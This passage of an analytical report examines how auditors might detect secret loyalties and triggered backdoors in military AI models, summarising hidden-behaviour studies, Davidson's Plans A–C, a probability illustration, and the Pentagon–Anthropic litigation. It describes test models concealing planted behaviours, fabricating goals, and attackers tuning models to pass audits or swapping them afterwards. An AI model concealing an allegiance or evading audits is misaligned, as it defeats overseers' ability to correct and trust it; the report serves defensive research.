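The agent often failed even when it had the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a guess is easier than coming up with the right one. In one case, summaries of a model's conversations plainly described enthusiasm that grew from message to message, but the agent attributed it to flattery. A list of principals gives auditors part of the guess in advance, so looking for loyalty may be easier than looking for hidden behaviour of any kind.

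### Getting a copy to confess

If a model hides a behaviour well, a second model trained to imitate it may hide that behaviour less well. Prasanna and colleagues trained new models, called students, on the answers that 14 of these test models gave to ordinary questions. They hoped the students would pick up knowledge of the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it.

They then asked originals and students 50 questions about themselves, under three standing instructions that varied in how strongly they pressed the models to be open. The originals confessed in about 4%, 7% and 22% of answers on average, and the students in 16%, 40% and 65%. The student figures come from whichever stage of training produced the most confessions. For some behaviours, confessions rose and then fell as training went on, perhaps because the student learned the secret before it learned to conceal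 it.

The extra confessions were useful to an investigator who didn't know the secret. A separate model read three random answers given under the most forceful instruction. It could name at least the topic of the hidden behaviour 78% of the time for students and 38% for originals.

Student models whose teacher had no hidden behaviour seldom confessed to anything on the list, but up to 16.5% of their answers described an aim that matched a hidden bias towards self-promotion. When pressed for a goal, these models tended to make one up, such as promoting the fictional company that had supposedly built them. This matters because AI company executives are among the most likely principals. A confession of loyalty to the developer is weak evidence unless a clean model confesses much less often.

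The method needs a student that shares the suspect model's original pretraining. Most of the gain disappeared when Prasanna and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family without that pretraining. An army would therefore need an earlier version of the model from the supplier. The gain was also much smaller for originals with the stricter training against confession, which admitted their behaviour in at most 1% of answers. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that this training had damaged the models' knowledge of their own behaviour. A model without that knowledge can't confess to favouring someone, and this might well be the case for a constant slant towards one brigade.

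### Favouritism inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for favouritism inside the model before it shows up in an answer. A model that serves a general has to represent him in some form and give his interests priority, and Kwon suggests searching for that priority. One way would be an internal principal swap, in which the auditor gives the model the same scene twice, once with the general and once with his rival, and compares the internal activity.

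The comparison is difficult because a military model has good reasons to treat some people differently. It should know more about the chief of staff than about a captain and give the chief's lawful orders more weight. The auditor has to separate these legitimate differences from a tendency to help the chief at other people's expense. A model with a constant bias may not weigh anyone's interests, which leaves the auditor less to find.

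Lamerton and Roger did not test such methods on their loyal models, although they describe white-box audits and training data checks in their conference abstract as likely necessary complements to black-box tests. Sheshadri and colleagues tested several, with mixed results. One of their models was biased against AI regulation, and the agent identified this bias through chat in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into features that people can label, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a second model trained to describe internal activity in words. But two tools that only varied the prompts reached 15.

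Across all the models, the internal tools did worse than the best prompting tools. One method, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the agent's success from 35.5% to 22.3% because models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a small, separate round of fine-tuning leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. An allegiance that built up gradually during a long training run might leave fainter traces.

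### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning might name the person it is trying to help, much as Grok 4's visible searches showed that it was looking up Musk's opinions. The reasoning could expose an allegiance even before the model acts on it because, as Kwon points out, a model with a standing allegiance has to judge whether each situation is a good opportunity, including those in which it does not act.

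The 2026 experiments give less reason to rely on this. When Lamerton and Roger prompted their models to continue a private scratchpad about whom they served, they found nothing at the first four levels, so the scratchpad did worse than a plain question. At level 5, it exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers from the largest model and in none from the smallest. The test is incomplete because the Qwen 2.5 models don't normally reason at length before answering, and a scratchpad that an auditor starts is different from one the model writes for its own use.

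Training can also remove the evidence and leave the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained most of the confessions out of their models' answers, but the hidden behaviours remained. An attacker could presumably do the same to written reasoning. A developer might do it by accident, by penalising suspicious reasoning until the model stopped writing it down.

Some favouritism may never enter the model's reasoning. A model that grants one faction's requests 55% of the time can give a sensible argument for every decision, and a reader who checks the arguments one at a time will find nothing wrong. Incriminating reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but its absence is weak evidence that the model can be trusted.

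### Comparing models from different suppliers

Banerjee proposes giving the same problem to models from several AI companies and having the models check each other's work, because one attacker is unlikely to have reached every company. American forces already use models from more than one company, so this is easier to try than methods that need a supplier's weights or training data.

A single disagreement between models is weak evidence of an allegiance. If two fair models each granted half of all fuel requests and decided independently, they would disagree about half the time. It is more useful to compare how often each model grants each faction's requests over many decisions. If one supplier's model favours faction A by five percentage points and the others don't, the tester can use the others in place of the clean version they lack. Detecting a gap of that size would take roughly 3,000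 requests from each faction, perhaps fewer because all the models see the same ones.

The army can also run the comparison on real requests during ordinary work, sending one model's answer to the staff and only logging the others. Because the requests are real, there is no test for a disloyal model to recognise. But this wouldn't expose a model that is disloyal only in a crisis, and by the time anyone saw a difference in the logs during a real crisis, the coup might be over.

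Models can also differ for innocent reasons. For example, one company may have trained its model to be cautious about urgent requests, which one faction may send more often. Comparing two models can show that they differ, but it takes at least a third to suggest which is the outlier, and even then the outlier may simply be better informed.

The method depends most on the suppliers being independent, but they may share an underlying model or a source of training text. A more direct danger is that an officer within the armed force who prepares one set of fine-tuning examples for all the suppliers could give every model the same allegiance. The comparison would then find no difference between them.

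## What a clean audit shows, and who can be trusted to run it

A clean audit of a military model has two separate results: none of the inputs tried triggered a hidden behaviour, and the model favoured no faction in the situations tried. A certificate marked only "clean" doesn't distinguish between them, although one may deserve far more confidence than the other.

### One verdict, two probabilities

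Suppose an audit tests 10,000 models, of which 100 have a triggered backdoor and another 100 have a standing allegiance. The audit catches 10% of the backdoors and 60% of the allegiances, and never raises a false alarm. These numbers are all invented for illustration.

| | Models before the audit | Caught | Passed as clean | Share of all models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered backdoor | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0.91% |
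| Standing allegiance | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.40% |
| Neither | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 | 98.69% |

The calculation is the same for both kinds:

- chance after a clean result = chance before × (1 − catch rate) / share of all models that pass

Nearly every model passes the audit, so a clean result reduces the chance of each problem by roughly the fraction of cases the audit catches. A clean result cuts the chance of an allegiance by more than half but hardly changes the chance of a backdoor. The audit would have to catch 99% of backdoors to reduce the chance of one from 1% to 0.01%.

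The starting estimate of how likely a model is to have a backdoor comes from a judgment about who had access to the model and who had a motive to alter it, since no test supplies it. If 10% of the models had backdoors, about 9% of those that passed the same audit would have one.

Repeating the audit helps only if each attempt could catch something the others missed. Ten audits that each caught 10% of backdoors would together catch about 65% if their failures were independent. But if a tester uses the same list of phrases every time, every run will miss a codeword that isn't on the list. A different method, such as inspecting the weights, would probably add more than another run.

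The catch rate also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who can run the audit himself can keep adjusting the model until it passes. The audit will almost never catch him, so a clean result is almost no evidence that he left the model alone, though it is still evidence that clumsier attackers did not alter it. In his research note for Forethought, Davidson suggests that an attacker who can practise against the auditors' methods may have a very strong advantage, and that companies should perhaps restrict who knows the details.

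He also proposes contests to test how far a clean result can be trusted. A red team poisons a model, and a blue team audits it with methods fixed in advance. If the blue team wins, the red team gets another advantage, such as more poisoned data, knowledge of the audit or access to the weights during training. Once the red team succeeds, the blue team may change its methods. An army could use the results to learn which attackers its audit can detect, and could list them on a certificate.

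### Where a triggered allegiance fits

A triggered allegiance, in which a codeword starts an open-ended effort to help someone, makes an audit's result harder to interpret. Like a backdoor, it is hidden at first, because the model treats everyone alike until it receives the codeword. After that, the model favors that someone as it would under a standing allegiance.

Suppose another hundred of the 10,000 models have a triggered allegiance, and the audit catches 10% of them, as it does with backdoors. An official who reads "no favouritism found" might assume that the 60% catch rate applies to all 200 models that could end up serving a particular person, and so expect the audit to have missed 80 of them. It would actually have missed 130, 40 with standing allegiances and 90 with triggered ones.

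Honest auditors would therefore report that the model showed no favouritism without a trigger. They would also list the people and factions they tested, because the result is weak evidence about anyone else.

### Davidson's three situations

How much an auditor can conclude also depends on what the developer did before and after the audit. Davidson's note describes three situations, which he calls Plans A, B and C.

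In Plan A, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from replacing a widely deployed model or its instructions. Auditors looking for a backdoor can then search the record for the training examples that created it, instead of guessing the codeword. In the illustration, if this raised the catch rate for backdoors from 10% to 50%, the chance of a backdoor after a clean result would fall to about 0.5%. But the record would not reveal a backdoor made by editing the weights directly.

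The same record can help auditors find an allegiance. If it contains an unusual number of examples about one general, they would know whose name to swap in their tests. But data can pass on a preference for something without mentioning it, as in the Phantom Transfer experiments, so a record with nothing suspicious in it is better evidence against a crude attack than against a subtle one. Davidson wants research into which attacks would still succeed under Plan A.

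Plan B is the same except that the company keeps no such record. A clean result is then only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because the auditors have to look for the trigger in the model itself. Davidson advises red teams in this situation to start with password loyalties, because he considers them worrying and very hard for audits to catch. The missing record weakens conclusions about standing allegiances less, because auditors can do a principal swap without the training data. Those conclusions still apply only to the names the auditors tried, and only if the model didn't recognise the test.

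Davidson expects that Plan B will eventually be insufficient and would use it only while companies prepare for Plan A. In his January 2026 note, he also guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. Lamerton and Roger's results four months later make this look optimistic, at least for narrow loyalties.

Under Plan C, the company audits the model but can't reliably prevent someone from replacing it afterwards. The audit then supports conclusions about the file the auditors examined and none about the model in the vehicle. Let s be the chance that someone has substituted a disloyal model, and r the chance that a model that passed the audit is disloyal:

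- chance that the model in service is disloyal = s + (1 − s) × r

In the original illustration, r is 1.3%, counting both backdoors and allegiances. If s is 1%, the chance that the model in service has either one is about 2.3%. Even a perfect audit would only reduce that chance to 1%, whether the substitute has a backdoor or an allegiance.

Davidson suspected that frontier AI companies were in this position when he wrote. If so, the easiest attack would probably be to train or instruct a model to be secretly loyal and swap it in, without poisoning anyone's data. He considers this purely a security problem because better machine-learning techniques can't solve it. An army can reduce this risk itself by checking that every machine runs the exact files the auditors examined, including the standing instructions.

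### Why every update reopens the question

An update replaces the audited model with another. Even though the replacement is authorised, the old audit result no longer applies to the model in service.

Suppose an army replaces its model every month, and each new version has a 1% chance of a new backdoor and a 1% chance of a new allegiance. With the same catch rates as before, the chance that at least one backdoor gets through in a year is about 10%, and the chance for an allegiance is about 5%. These figures are based on the updates being independent, which would be wrong if one insider worked on all of them or if most came from people with no motive to interfere.

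A full audit of each version may take longer than the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models. If the supplier has only fine-tuned the existing model, a record of training data would help, because the auditors could concentrate on the new examples. They could also compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's, but this can't rule out a backdoor or allegiance that was already in the old version. If the model is completely new, the auditors have far more to examine.

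Some changes call for a new audit even when the weights stay the same. A model may have had little chance to act on an allegiance during the audit, leaving auditors little evidence of it. Access to new software may give the model much more chance to act on it. New instructions or a new store of documents could also introduce a trigger that the audit did not cover.

Banerjee and Aarne accept that defenders may never be certain a model is free of tampering. They therefore recommend monitoring that can detect and block malicious behaviour during use, as well as protecting the development systems, checking the training data and auditing the model. They consider all four approaches significantly underdeveloped. If a monitor comes from the same development pipeline as the model it watches, an attacker may have compromised both.

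### The interested auditor

An auditor's own loyalties also affect what a clean result means. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the institutions able to check frontier models for secret loyalties are all in the executive branch. They include the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These agencies have strong reasons to look for loyalty to a foreign state or to the model's developer, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the officials they answer to.

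AI companies also depend on those officials. The commentary cites agreements worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon made with four companies in 2025, and the executive branch's power over chip export licences, antitrust cases and security approvals. It argues that nobody has to demand a secret loyalty, because companies in heavily regulated industries learn to anticipate what their regulators want.

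The commentary's example of such pressure is the Biden White House urging social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The example shows that officials will pressure technology companies, but planting a secret loyalty in a model is very different from removing posts, because engineers would have to build the loyalty and keep it secret.

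An auditor's blind spot could matter a great deal in a search for allegiances. Suppose half of the 100 disloyal models in the illustration serve foreign states or companies, and half serve officials at home. Suppose also that the auditors don't consider their own superiors as suspects, so they catch 30 of the models that serve outsiders and none that serve officials. Of the 70 models that pass, 50 serve officials, and those officials include the people best placed to attempt a coup.

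Searching for a codeword depends less on the auditor's choice of suspects, because a scan of the weights can find a trigger without anyone guessing whom it would help. But an auditor who finds a codeword, such as a phrase that immobilises the army's vehicles, could keep it for himself instead of reporting it.

The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive, either in the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use, report to Congress, and publish its results where possible. Until then, the foundation suggests, independent researchers can audit commercial models, which congressional offices also use. Such audits would help less with military models, because a clean result for the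 commercial version does not cover later fine-tuning for the armed forces.

The commentary also expects some companies to welcome outside audits, because a company under pressure to plant a backdoor could reply that auditors would detect it. That would not be true with current methods, although the risk of detection might still deter some officials from asking for one.

One objection to the proposal is secrecy. Auditors of a military model may need classified data and realistic war plans, and every additional person who knows the tests could leak them to someone who wants to practise against them. A congressional evaluator could employ people with security clearances and publish only its verdict and the categories of principals it tested. Outsiders would then have to trust it without seeing most of its evidence, as they already do with the executive agencies.

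The evaluator would also need to be competent, which requires specialists, computing power, and access to weights and training data. The commentary takes its technical agenda from Banerjee and Aarne's report but gives no evidence that the Government Accountability Office could carry it out. Banerjee and Aarne rely mostly on the executive branch. They want intelligence agencies to test the security of AI companies, private security firms to try poisoning frontier models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards. This makes sense for foreign attackers, but it leaves senior domestic officials largely unexamined.

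A third objection is that an evaluator could misuse its access. The commentary calls evaluation "dual-use" because the access needed to check a model could also help someone shape it. Moving the evaluator to Congress doesn't remove that danger, since legislators belong to factions too, and a president's party often controls Congress. Giving the evaluator a copy of the model, with no means of changing the original, would prevent direct tampering but would not stop a staff member from selling a codeword.

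The executive is also less united than the argument implies. An intelligence chief may have strong reasons to check whether a model secretly serves the defence minister, but such rivalry is a poor safeguard when one official can dismiss the others.

Two auditors with opposed interests would be better than either alone. If they examined identical copies of the model and had to submit their findings before seeing each other's, neither could hide something the other had also found. Both could still miss the same codeword, and involving more people would increase the risk of leaks.

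### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, American courts considered who can change a model that an armed force already uses. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about the fear of a future change, not a discovered backdoor.

Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. In late February and early March, the government designated the company a supply chain risk, eventually under two different statutes.

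In a March filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations if the company felt that the military was crossing its "red lines". The Pentagon therefore feared Anthropic's control over both a model already in service and the training of a model before delivery.

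Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington in an April brief, described in Axios' *Anthropic*, that after deployment it had no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch". It added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

By August, the government had dropped its claim about continuing access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". In the order, "backdoor access" means a way into a deployed system, not a triggered behaviour in the weights. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

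According to the order, the version of Claude for national security users records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the recording system can't change the model's behaviour. Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses the model either. These restrictions limit what the company could do to a model in service, but they also mean Anthropic might not notice if someone on the military side altered it.

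The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on AI, and that the designation went beyond its statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon's position, disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the court gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

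On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation and that the government did not have to show a bad motive. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but found the Pentagon's fear of future restrictions reasonable.

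The government's concession about access after deployment did not decide the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. An audit of the current model could not settle the concern about updates, which Judge Katsas, one of the majority, had raised at the hearing in May. He told Anthropic's lawyer that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

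Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers intentionally subversive or deceptive manipulation and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. National Law Review warns that the ruling could apply to any software supplier able to send out updates. The majority treats control over training and updates as a security risk whatever the supplier intends, but every model supplier has that control.

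The California injunction still blocks one of the two designations, but the other remains in force and lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which also lists the Foundation for American Innovation among the groups that filed briefs supporting the company. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely.

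In September, before the litigation had ended, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers. Those suppliers also train their models and provide the updates, so the Pentagon still has to decide who will audit each new version and whose interests the auditors will test for.
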